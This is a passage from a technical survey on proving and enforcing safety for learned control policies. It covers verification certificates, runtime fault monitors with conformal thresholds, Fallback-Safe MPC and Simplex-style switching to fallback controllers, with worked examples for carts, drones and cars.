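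MOSAIC divides the starting states into boxes and splits each box until the policy takes the same action throughout every piece. For each possible fault, it pushes the piece through the dynamics with interval arithmetic. The resulting boxes become the states of a finite MDP. An MDP normally leaves the choice of action open, but here the policy has already fixed the action, and the open choice is where in the box the real state lies. By taking the worst choice at every step, a standard model-checking program obtains an upper bound on the failure probability for every state in the starting box. (Multi-objective model checking computes several such quantities on one model.)

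Suppose the cart carries out a command twice with probability 0.2, and fails if it ends up more than half a metre short of the mark. From anywhere in [1, 2], the command is −1. A normal step leads to [0, 1] and a doubled one to [−1, 0], which overlaps the failure region, so the one-step bound for the whole box is 0.2. Splitting the box at 1.5 leaves the bound at 0.2 for [1, 1.5] but lowers it to 0 for [1.5, 2]. MOSAIC refines its results in the same way.

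Bacci and Parker tried this on two standard problems, balancing a pendulum (two state variables) and balancing a pole on a moving cart (four). Each policy had three layers of 64 units, and each action had a 20 percent chance of happening twice. The upper bound on the probability of failure was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, and 50 rounds of refinement enlarged that part. The bound for the pole was close to zero over large parts of its starting region.

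All of these bounds cover seven steps, or about a seventh of a second in the standard version of the pole problem. Even so, the pendulum's model grew to about 225,000 states, and the two analyses took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. This work is old and the problems are small, but its theorem accounts for faults, which most later proofs about learned policies do not.

### Certificates that hold for ever

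Step-by-step methods need more computation as the time horizon grows, and their guarantees cover only that horizon. A certificate is a function of the state that makes it possible to prove a guarantee for unlimited time by checking single steps.

A Lyapunov function *V* measures how far the system is from a goal state. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink at every step. If *g*(*x*) is the state that follows *x* under the learned policy, the condition is

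$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

For the cart, *V*(*x*) = *x* satisfies this on [0, 2] with κ = 1/2, because the new position is at most *x*/2 by the linear bound above. Checking one step therefore proves that the cart never passes 2 metres and converges to the mark.

On harder problems, the condition usually fails far from the goal, so the proof covers only states with *V*(*x*) below some level ρ. Li and colleagues have the verifier check that every state in a surrounding box either has *V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, which puts it outside the claim, or leads to a next state that is still in the box and has a smaller *V*. If every state passes, the states in the box with *V*(*x*) < ρ form an invariant set.

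A barrier function *h* proves safety without convergence. It is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition inside the safe set is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

so *h* may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. In the earlier example of a car braking before a wall, *d* − *v*²/10 is a barrier function, since full braking keeps it constant.

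For most systems nobody can write down a suitable function, so a second neural network learns one. The learner adjusts this network, and often the policy as well, until the conditions hold on sampled states. The verifier then searches the whole box for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the cycle repeats. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid, no matter how the learner found it. The verifier may also run out of time before it can do either.

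Li and colleagues point out that this loop can produce networks that are hard to verify. Their alternative, certified training, uses the verifier's bounds as a training signal. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify. However, the proof then applies to a policy trained to be easy to verify, which may achieve a lower return than one trained for return alone.

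According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), verified neural Lyapunov functions scale to systems with six to twelve state variables.

### Certificates that include reaching a goal

With random disturbances, *V* can't shrink on every run, but it can shrink on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. If a non-negative function *W* falls by at least ε in expectation at every step until the system reaches its goal, then the system reaches the goal with probability 1. The expected number of steps from state *s* is at most *W*(*s*)/ε, which is 60 when *W*(*s*) = 30 and ε = 0.5.

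Reach-avoid certificates add a safety condition. *VeRecycle* (2025) uses a version by Žikelić and colleagues. Suppose the system must reach its target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ = 0.95. The certificate is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) = 20 in every unsafe state. Wherever it is at most 20 and the system has not yet reached the target, its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.95.

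*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a counterpart for systems without randomness. If *V* falls by at least ε at every step between an outer level *c*₂ and an inner level *c*₁, and all states in between are safe, every run enters the inner region within about (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/ε steps.

These results come close to a joint guarantee. If the reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the certificate above proves both that the system is safe and that its expected return is at least 0.95. This reward is a crude measure of performance, though, because a robot that arrives safely earns all of it, however long it takes and however much energy it uses.

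Reinforcement learning already produces a function that resembles a certificate, the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that the resemblance can be exact. Suppose the reward is 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere, and the system never leaves that region once inside. Before arrival, the value of a state is γ times the expected value of the next one, so the expected value rises by a factor of 1/γ at each step. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a function that falls in expectation. If the expected time to the goal is at most *H* steps from every state, the fall is at least

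$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H-1}$$

Abate and colleagues confirmed this on a small grid world, where they could calculate the values exactly, but a neural network only estimates them. For γ = 0.97 and *H* = 100, the guaranteed fall is about 0.0015 on a scale that runs up to 33, so even a small estimation error could hide it.

### What limits these proofs

Corsi and colleagues note that deciding whether a network has an unsafe input is NP-complete, and that finding all the safe regions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual networks are easy to verify.

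The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on the property being proved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the networks in the two benchmarks for control certificates have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A typical proof about an image classifier covers small changes to one picture, whereas a control certificate has to hold over a whole region of states. Halving that region once along each axis gives 64 boxes for six variables and 4,096 for twelve. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has at least 36 variables, counting the positions and speeds of its joints and body, and the same halving gives about 69 billion boxes.

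Cameras make verification even harder, because every pixel is an input. One benchmark, in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids the problem by attaching a second network that generates the picture from two state variables and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate. For the large vision and language models that some robots now use, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends verifying smaller components and interfaces instead.

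A proof may also fail to hold on the computer that runs the policy. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software. The proof covers only the weights that the verifier examined, so it no longer applies if a flipped bit changes one of them.

A fault in the machine can also make the model of the dynamics wrong. If the cart's motor delivers only half of each commanded movement, a cart at 2 metres moves to 1.5, and the certificate with κ = 1/2 is false. A certificate with κ = 1/4 covers both the healthy and the weakened motor, but it guarantees only that the cart is within about 11 centimetres of the mark after ten steps, compared with 2 millimetres for the original. If the motor stops working, the cart stays where it is, which is safe, but it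 never reaches the mark. If the motor runs backwards, the cart hits the wall.

A proof can allow for faults described in advance. Under Li and colleagues' condition for bounded disturbances, if a disturbance adds at most *v* to the Lyapunov function in one step, the state stays in the certified region as long as *v*/κ is at most ρ. A weakened motor may fit within such a bound, but a reversed one will not. Because the proof is done offline, it cannot be used to detect when a running machine has left the assumed conditions.

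## Runtime monitors that detect faults

A proof completed before deployment can't show whether its assumptions still hold during operation. A runtime monitor is meant to check this while the machine is running. At each step it computes a score that should be low in normal operation and high when something is wrong, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fallback controller can then take over. The monitor can miss a fault, which leaves the learned policy controlling a faulty machine, or raise a false alarm, which reduces return unnecessarily.

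### What a monitor measures

Many monitors measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for such monitors, include the Mahalanobis distance, which takes normal variation into account. Let μ be the average observation in normal runs and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. The score of an observation *x* is

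$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For a single reading, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. With several readings, the score can be high even if each one is ordinary, because the combination is unusual. A drone that tilts forward usually moves forward, so a forward tilt combined with backward motion scores high. Another monitor in this family uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error serves as the score because the network has learned to reconstruct only normal data.

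Distance monitors miss faults that produce ordinary readings. If a sensor delivers every reading half a second late, each reading still looks like the training data.

An ensemble monitor trains several networks on the same prediction task, each from different starting weights or a different sample of the data. The networks agree where they had plenty of data and tend to disagree elsewhere. If *M* networks predict the next state as ŝ⁽¹⁾, …, ŝ⁽ᴹ⁾, with average s̄, the score is

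$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\|^2$$

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ensembles reliably detected unfamiliar situations, while a method based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, did not. However, an ensemble's disagreement measures only how much its networks' predictions differ, without comparing them to what happens next. If a motor fails during an ordinary flight, the networks all predict the outcome for a working motor, so they still agree.

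A dynamics monitor would notice the dead motor, because it compares the predicted next state with the actual one:

$$z_t = \big\|s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2$$

Here *f* is a model trained on normal runs to predict how the machine responds to action *a* in state *s*. A widely used version, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), draws many predictions from several networks and uses the smallest error, so a step counts as abnormal only if no prediction is close.

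Wear may raise the prediction error too little to stand out at any one step. A cumulative sum adds up the excess:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

where *e* is the error, ν its normal average and *k* an allowance for noise. If the error normally averages 1, wear raises it to 1.5, and *k* is 0.2, the sum grows by 0.3 per step and reaches a threshold of 6 after 20 steps.

The last family checks a condition that an engineer has written down. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, use a safety envelope for a small rover, which can limit its speed *v* and its distance *d* from obstacles. With both limits, the score could be

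$$z = \max(v-v_{\max},\; d_{\min}-d)$$

and the alarm sounds when *z* is above zero. The condition can also come from the fallback controller's recoverable set, or it can be a time limit, as in the design by Su and colleagues, which switches controllers once an observation is too late. These monitors need no training data and their alarms have a clear meaning, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and the rover's envelope fails if the distance sensor does.

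### Setting the threshold from calibration data

Examples of faults are scarce, so engineers usually set the threshold from normal runs. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this with a guaranteed error rate. The engineer takes *n* normal runs that played no part in training the monitor, records the highest score in each and sorts these values. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the value at rank

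$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counted from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th value. If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a bound of this kind on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but 99 runs are too few for an α below 1 percent, because the formula then requires a 100th value.

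Some implementations are looser. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile, without the correction for sample size, and so treats the error rate as approximate.

The bound also depends on exchangeability, meaning that a new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons this fails in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour. If an engineer calibrates a robot's monitor in summer and cold grease raises the prediction error in winter, a healthy robot could set off the alarm on most winter runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies its thresholds to tasks missing from the calibration data. The bound doesn't cover these tasks, and the evidence that the thresholds carry over is that scores on successful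 runs looked similar.

Even when exchangeability holds, calibrating on normal runs does not limit how many faults a monitor misses. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the 5 percent bound on false alarms but catch only about 5 percent of faults. Bounding missed faults requires calibration runs that contain faults.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) calibrates a monitor on faults and analyses it together with its fallback. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. The learned part of the system is a neural network that estimates the machine's state from camera images, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

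The state estimate is never exact, so the designer chooses a perception error set, which contains the errors the planner can tolerate. A perception fault occurs when the difference between the true and estimated state falls outside this set. A larger set triggers the fallback less often but makes the planner more conservative all the time.

After a perception fault, the machine has only simple measurements left, such as its speed. The fallback therefore tries to bring the machine into a recovery set, a set of safe states that it never leaves under a simple recovery policy using only those measurements. For a delivery drone, this set could be all states in which it has landed away from roads and trees with its motors off.

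At every step, the planner computes both a normal plan and a fallback plan, which must begin with the same command. The fallback plan uses only the simple measurements and must end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance within known limits and every error in the perception error set. If the camera works at step 10 and fails at step 11, the drone has already carried out the first command of the fallback plan computed at step 10 and can finish that plan without the camera.

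The theorem guarantees that the machine respects its limits on states and commands at all times, including after the alarm, under two main conditions. The planner must find a valid pair of plans at the start, and the perception error must stay within its set at every step before the alarm. The second condition means that the monitor misses no fault. An alarm that always went off would also satisfy this condition, but the machine would do no useful work.

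For a realistic monitor, Sinha and colleagues bound the probability of a miss. They use calibration runs in which they know the true state, and record the monitor's score at the first faulty step of each run that has one. They then set the alarm so that it would miss roughly a fraction δ of these faults. With *N* recorded faults,

$$\Pr(\text{miss}\mid\text{fault}) \;\le\; \delta+\frac{1}{N+1}+D$$

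where *D* measures how much the first faults in deployment differ from those in calibration. Scores within a run depend on one another, but first faults from separate runs are independent, so the usual conformal argument applies. The same sum also bounds the probability that the machine violates any limit during a run of fixed length. With 99 recorded faults, δ = 0.04 and *D* = 0, it is 5 percent.

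*D* is zero if the environment has not changed and the calibration runs used the same planner, with a supervisor that knew the true state and triggered the fallback at the first fault. Sinha and colleagues note that otherwise *D* cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

Fallback-Safe MPC was tested on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. When the drone's vision failed during a landing, it crashed under an ordinary planner, but under Fallback-Safe MPC it aborted the landing and flew away. In another test, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. Under Fallback-Safe MPC, it slowed down before the road until it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. Under a version that looked for a fallback only after the fault occurred, the drone crash-landed on the road.

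The team tested the monitor on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. The perception network had been trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The tolerated error was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres from the centre line. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero even when the bound on misses was only 5 percent. With the bound at 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 percent of those that braked would have left it without braking.

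This safety guarantee accounts for the monitor's mistakes, which is rare, but it covers only perception faults. It assumes that the dynamics model is correct and that the simple measurements are always accurate, so a failed brake or a faulty speed sensor invalidates it. The method also proves no bound on the return, so it doesn't guarantee safety and performance together. Up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, and the method has no way to resume normal control after an alarm.

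### Whether the alarm comes in time

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied in *Can you trust your Agent?* whether detecting unfamiliar inputs makes policies trained by reinforcement learning safer. Their policy moved a box to a target with a robot arm and succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, without a dangerous drop. They then made five changes, one at a time: a bigger box, a heavier one, a sphere instead of a box, a start near the table's edge, and a box that moved. Dangerous drops then occurred in 12 to 68 of every 100 runs, depending on the change.

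They compared three monitors, first by the standard measure, AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a changed environment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. They then set each monitor's alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores and checked whether the alarm came early enough to keep the box from falling by freezing the arm as a fallback. To find the deadline, they replayed each run and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on how the environment had changed.

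| Monitor | AUROC | Drops with an alarm in time | Runs without a drop that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training state | 0.90 | 52% | 85% |
| Prediction several steps ahead | 0.89 | 55% | 84% |
| PEDM | 0.90 | 65% | 81% |

The monitors gave a timely alarm for only 10 to 43 percent of the drops with the heavy box, which looks normal until the arm touches it. With the moving box, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, however early the alarm came.

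The last column is high because an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. The policy still delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 runs. Haider and colleagues call this kind of detection "overly sensitive but not very specific". They didn't let the monitors trigger the fallback during a run, so the study doesn't measure how often the complete system would have dropped the box, or how much return it would have lost.

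A possible remedy is to require a second warning sign. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. Requiring both signals preserves the false-alarm bound of each, but the monitor misses any failure that affects only one. Across five environments, it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, although the policies it monitored had learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

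Many scores drift upwards during a normal run, so a monitor can seem to detect a fault just because the fault comes late. Newer tests correct for this. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares each step after the fault with the same step of a healthy run, which lowered one monitor's average AUROC on a simulated lunar lander from 0.90 to 0.54. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over nine faults, 0.87, but with its threshold set at the highest score in a set of normal data, it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. A monitor that used summary statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.84, but needed only 49 steps.

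The hardest faults to detect were delayed observations, where the best AUROC was 0.70, and a change in the dynamics that affected only one of the four actions, where it was 0.64. Detectors were already known to struggle with faults that unfold over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the then-leading methods failed on disturbances correlated from one step to the next.

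The same team's later study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares 15 monitors on six tasks, with ten policies for each. The best one, ACTI, scores each transition with two dynamics models, one predicting forwards and the other backwards. It compares the score with what is normal at that point in a run and averages over the last 20 steps. Its average AUROC was 0.96, against 0.92 for PEDM, and it raised its alarm after 11 steps on average. With the threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of faulty steps, it also flagged 13 percent of healthy ones, compared with 22 percent for PEDM. A version without the backward model had a similar AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

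These results show a clear improvement in detection but are weaker evidence about safety. The averages cover only four kinds of fault, and for three of them the researchers altered the recorded observations after the run, so the policy never acted on a faulty reading. On delayed observations, ACTI reached only about 0.68 on two tasks. The thresholds used to measure its speed also flagged about 5 percent of healthy steps, or 50 in a run of 1,000. A fallback that took over permanently at the first alarm would probably control most healthy runs.

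### What misses and false alarms cost

An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 95 percent of faults but raises a false alarm in 2 percent of healthy runs. After any alarm, the fallback controller takes over, which reduces the run's return by 40 percent. The fallback fails in 1 percent of the real faults it handles and never in a healthy run, and a failed run has a return of zero.

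Out of 100,000 runs, 100 have a fault. The monitor misses 5 of these, and the fallback fails in about 1 of the other 95, so about 6 runs end in an unhandled failure. The monitor also raises 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy runs, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or 4.5 percent, are real. Average return falls by about 0.8 percent, almost entirely because of false alarms.

Moving the threshold changes all of these figures. The table assumes that the highest scores of healthy and faulty runs follow two bell curves of equal width.

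| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms in healthy runs | Unhandled failures per 100,000 runs | Loss of average return | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0.10% | none |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 21 | 0.13% | 29% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 6 | 0.84% | 4.5% |
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 2 | 3.4% | 1.2% |

As the alarm threshold drops, the system gives up more return for each additional failure it prevents. With the high threshold, it gives up the return of about 1.4 healthy runs per failure prevented. Moving to the middle threshold prevents 15 more failures and gives up about 49 runs' return for each, and moving to the low one prevents another 4 at about 660 runs' return each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. Lowering the threshold can't reduce failures below 1 in 100,000 runs, because the fallback fails in 1 percent of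 faults. If the alarm always sounded, the system would lose 40 percent of its return and still fail once in 100,000 runs.

An engineer could guarantee the 2 percent false-alarm rate with as few as 49 healthy calibration runs. The 95 percent detection rate is much harder to guarantee because the bound by Sinha and colleagues needs at least 20 recorded faults, which would take about 20,000 runs to collect if faults occurred naturally. Causing faults deliberately would be faster, but *D* would be zero only if the artificial faults resembled the natural ones.

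## Fallback controllers and the rule for switching to them

An alarm helps only if the fallback controller can still save the machine when it takes over. In the robot-arm study by Haider and colleagues, the monitors were designed to detect unfamiliar situations and often failed to raise an alarm in time. A switching rule can instead test at every step whether the fallback controller would still succeed if the learned policy kept control for one more step.

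### The Simplex architecture

Most rules for switching to a fallback controller belong to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented in 1998 as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. A new control program may work better than the old one, but engineers have little experience with it. They therefore keep the old program in reserve and let the new one control the machine only while the old one could still recover from the new one's mistakes. A learned policy can serve as the new program.

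*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally steers the robot. The fallback controller is an established method that steers towards a point further along the path. The decision module contains the switching rule. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can intervene.

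The safety proof covers only the fallback controller and the decision module, so it holds for a policy of any size or quality. A decision module that always chose the fallback controller would also be safe, as Musau and colleagues point out, but the machine would gain nothing from the policy. The difficulty is switching late enough to benefit from the policy but early enough for the fallback controller to keep the machine safe.

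### Recoverable sets

An obvious rule is to let the policy act unless its next command would lead to an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues show with three states that this can be too late:

| Current state | Next state under the fallback controller | Next state under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₀ (start) | *q*₀ | *q*₁ |
| *q*₁ | unsafe | unsafe |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

At *q*₀ the rule permits the policy's command because *q*₁ is not itself unsafe, but from *q*₁ both controllers lead to the unsafe state. Checking more steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the chain of states between *q*₁ and the unsafe state could always be longer than the number of steps checked. In more realistic simulations of vehicles following a leader, Miller and colleagues easily found cases in which rules that only checked for upcoming unsafe states led to violations.

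The remedy is to let the policy act only if its command leads to a state in a recoverable set, and to use the fallback controller otherwise. A set *R* is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback controller leads from every state in *R* to a state in *R*. Any union of recoverable sets is also recoverable, so there is always a largest one. In the example, the largest recoverable set contains only *q*₀.

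We can prove by induction that this is safe. The machine starts in *R*. Suppose it is in *R* at some step. If the policy acts, the next state is in *R* because the check before each policy action ensures this. If the fallback controller acts, the next state is in *R* by the definition of a recoverable set. The machine therefore stays forever in *R*, which contains no unsafe states.

The proof holds however the policy chooses its commands, but it assumes that the decision module has access to the current state and can predict the next one exactly. The rule can also be too cautious, because it forbids every excursion from *R*, even one that the policy would have ended safely.

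### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A decision module that acts every 0.1 seconds can't wait until the car is 25 metres away, because the policy might accelerate during the next step. If the engine can add 3 metres per second every second, the car covers another 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second, so the switch must come by

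$$2.0+\frac{20.3^2}{2\times 8}\approx 27.8\ \text{metres}.$$

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020), designers commonly shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one control step. A decision module that tests the actual command can switch slightly later. If the policy commands coasting, for instance, 27.0 metres is enough. A better fallback controller also allows a later switch, since a car that brakes harder needs less room.

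Now suppose a fault halves the braking. The car then needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and the proof no longer applies, as in the earlier example of weakened brakes. If the policy uses its last permitted step to accelerate, the fallback controller takes control 25.8 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at 14.4 metres per second.

The Simplex architecture protects against faults in the policy, such as poor training or a corrupted weight, because the decision module checks where each command leads. It doesn't protect against faults in parts that the policy and the fallback controller share, which include the brakes and tyres and often the sensors and computer. If the distance sensor reads 10 percent too high, the car is only 25.2 metres from the wall when the reading is 27.8, and it can crash even with perfect brakes. Separate hardware or the restart scheme of Abdi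 and colleagues can protect the computer, but few machines have a second set of brakes.

A designer can allow for the brake fault in advance by computing the boundary for half the braking force. At 20 metres per second, the switch then has to come 53.5 metres from the obstacle. At 27.8 metres, the policy may drive at no more than 14.2 metres per second instead of 20, even while the brakes are healthy. Alternatively, the designer can estimate the braking force during operation and move the boundary accordingly, but then the proof requires that the estimate is never too high.

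### Ellipsoids from a linear model

Most machines' recoverable sets have no simple formula like the car's. Miller and colleagues found one for the simplest of their five scenarios, in which one car follows another on a straight line. Jäger and colleagues suggest starting from the fallback controller's region of attraction, the states from which it is sure to stabilize the machine, and removing the states that break a safety rule. The remaining set must also be invariant, meaning that the machine never leaves it under the fallback controller. For example, their robot can turn by at most 0.5 radians per second, so at its top speed of 1 metre per second its tightest circle has a radius of 2 metres. If it is half a metre from its path and driving straight away from it at that speed, it is still inside the permitted one-metre band and the fallback controller may eventually bring it back, but it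 will leave the band unless it slows down.

For a linear model there is a standard method. Suppose a drone has to stay within 1 metre of a straight path. Its sideways distance from the path is *x* and its sideways speed is *v*, and the fallback controller applies a sideways acceleration of −*x* − *v*. Consider the function

$$V = 3x^2+2xv+2v^2,\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=-2x^2-2v^2.$$

Since *V* never rises, the drone stays inside any ellipse *V* ≤ *c* that it starts in. The recoverable set is the largest such ellipse that fits between *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, which has *c* = 2.5. The decision module only has to evaluate *V*, which takes a few multiplications.

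In general, *V* has the form *x*ᵀ*Px* for a matrix *P*, and a program finds *P* by solving a linear matrix inequality, a type of optimization problem that computers solve reliably. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method produces both the fallback controller and the switching rule when the dynamics and the limits are linear, but that nonlinear systems have no such direct method. A linear model of a nonlinear machine is accurate only near one operating point, so Jäger and colleagues require the decision module to switch before the machine reaches states where the approximation fails.

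An ellipse also excludes some states from which the fallback controller could keep the system safe. On the centre line, the drone's ellipse allows a sideways speed of up to 1.12 metres per second, but the fallback controller could keep the drone within the band from a starting speed of 1.83 metres per second. A different *P* may give a better ellipse, but none will match the true boundary exactly.

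### Barrier certificates

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace the ellipse with a barrier function *h*, which allows more flexible shapes. Their method, BC-Simplex, derives the switching rule from *h* automatically. If the policy proposes command *u* in state *x*, a Taylor expansion predicts the value of *h* at the end of a control step of length η:

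$$\hat h(x,u)=h(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^{i}$$

Here *h*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *i*-th time derivative of *h* under that command. The decision module subtracts λ(*u*), the largest possible error of the expansion, and switches if the result is zero or less. λ is valid only while every state variable stays within its operating limits, so the module also switches if any variable could cross a limit during the step. The formula bounds *h* only at the end of the step, but the proof applies it to every moment in between. The test would not detect *h* falling below zero and recovering within one step, though this is unlikely when steps are short.

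The designer needs equations that describe the machine, and the main technique for finding *h* requires them to be polynomials. Nearly all the computation happens before deployment. Damare and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The resulting functions had between 41 and 92 terms, and the decision module could evaluate them within a 3.2-millisecond control step.

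The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, brought the solar panels' voltage to its target in an average of 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on which sources were connected, compared with 102 to 116 for the fallback controller. The rule never triggered a switch in these runs. In a test of the rule, a controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the policy. The switch came after an average of 127.4 steps, at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps before the voltage would have crossed its limit of 494.4 volts.

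The network ran on a computer off campus, so its commands arrived one control step late. This should not affect safety, because the decision module checks each command against the state in which the machine will carry it out. Errors in the model are a greater concern. For the configuration used in the switching test, the simplified equations behind *h* gave voltages within 0.08 percent of the detailed simulator's. This error is well below the 0.46 percent margin at the switch, but the theorem doesn't include it, and a damaged inverter could make it larger.

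### Reachable sets computed while the machine runs

Musau and colleagues compute reachable sets during operation, because a boundary computed in advance cannot account for unknown obstacles. They use a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Every 50 milliseconds, the decision module assumes that the proposed command will stay constant for one second and computes a series of boxes that contain every position the car could reach in that time. If any box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller takes over.

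The program has 25 milliseconds for this. It starts with coarse time steps and keeps halving them as long as another round should fit in the time left. The boxes always contain the true reachable set, so stopping early can cause an unnecessary switch but can't make the program miss a collision that the model predicts. However, the car's computer doesn't run a real-time operating system, so the program can occasionally run past its deadline.

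The method requires a model of the car with four state variables, limits on disturbances and parameter errors, and a model of the other cars, which the researchers assume will keep their speed and direction. It needs no model of the policy. In tests without the fallback controller, one controller, a camera-based network trained by imitation, collided many times on an empty track at speeds above 0.5 metres per second.

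The car could stop from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second in roughly one second, but the fallback controller steers towards the widest gap instead of stopping. Musau and colleagues chose not to verify this controller. In their tests it collided less often than the other controllers, yet the reachability program labelled many of its commands unsafe because it drove close to the walls. The program can prove, within its assumptions, that the car won't collide in the next second, but not that the car will be in a recoverable set. As in the three-state example, a command can be safe for the whole time horizon and still lead to a state from which the fallback controller can't avoid failure.

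### A stored sequence of safe commands

The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues needs neither a verified fallback controller nor a precomputed boundary. The decision module always holds a sequence of commands it has already checked. When the policy proposes a command, the fallback controller adds more commands to form a complete plan. The module simulates the plan, or computes its reachable sets if there is uncertainty, and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and could safely repeat the last command forever. It then carries out the first command of the new plan. If the new plan fails the check or the check takes too long, the module continues with the old plan.

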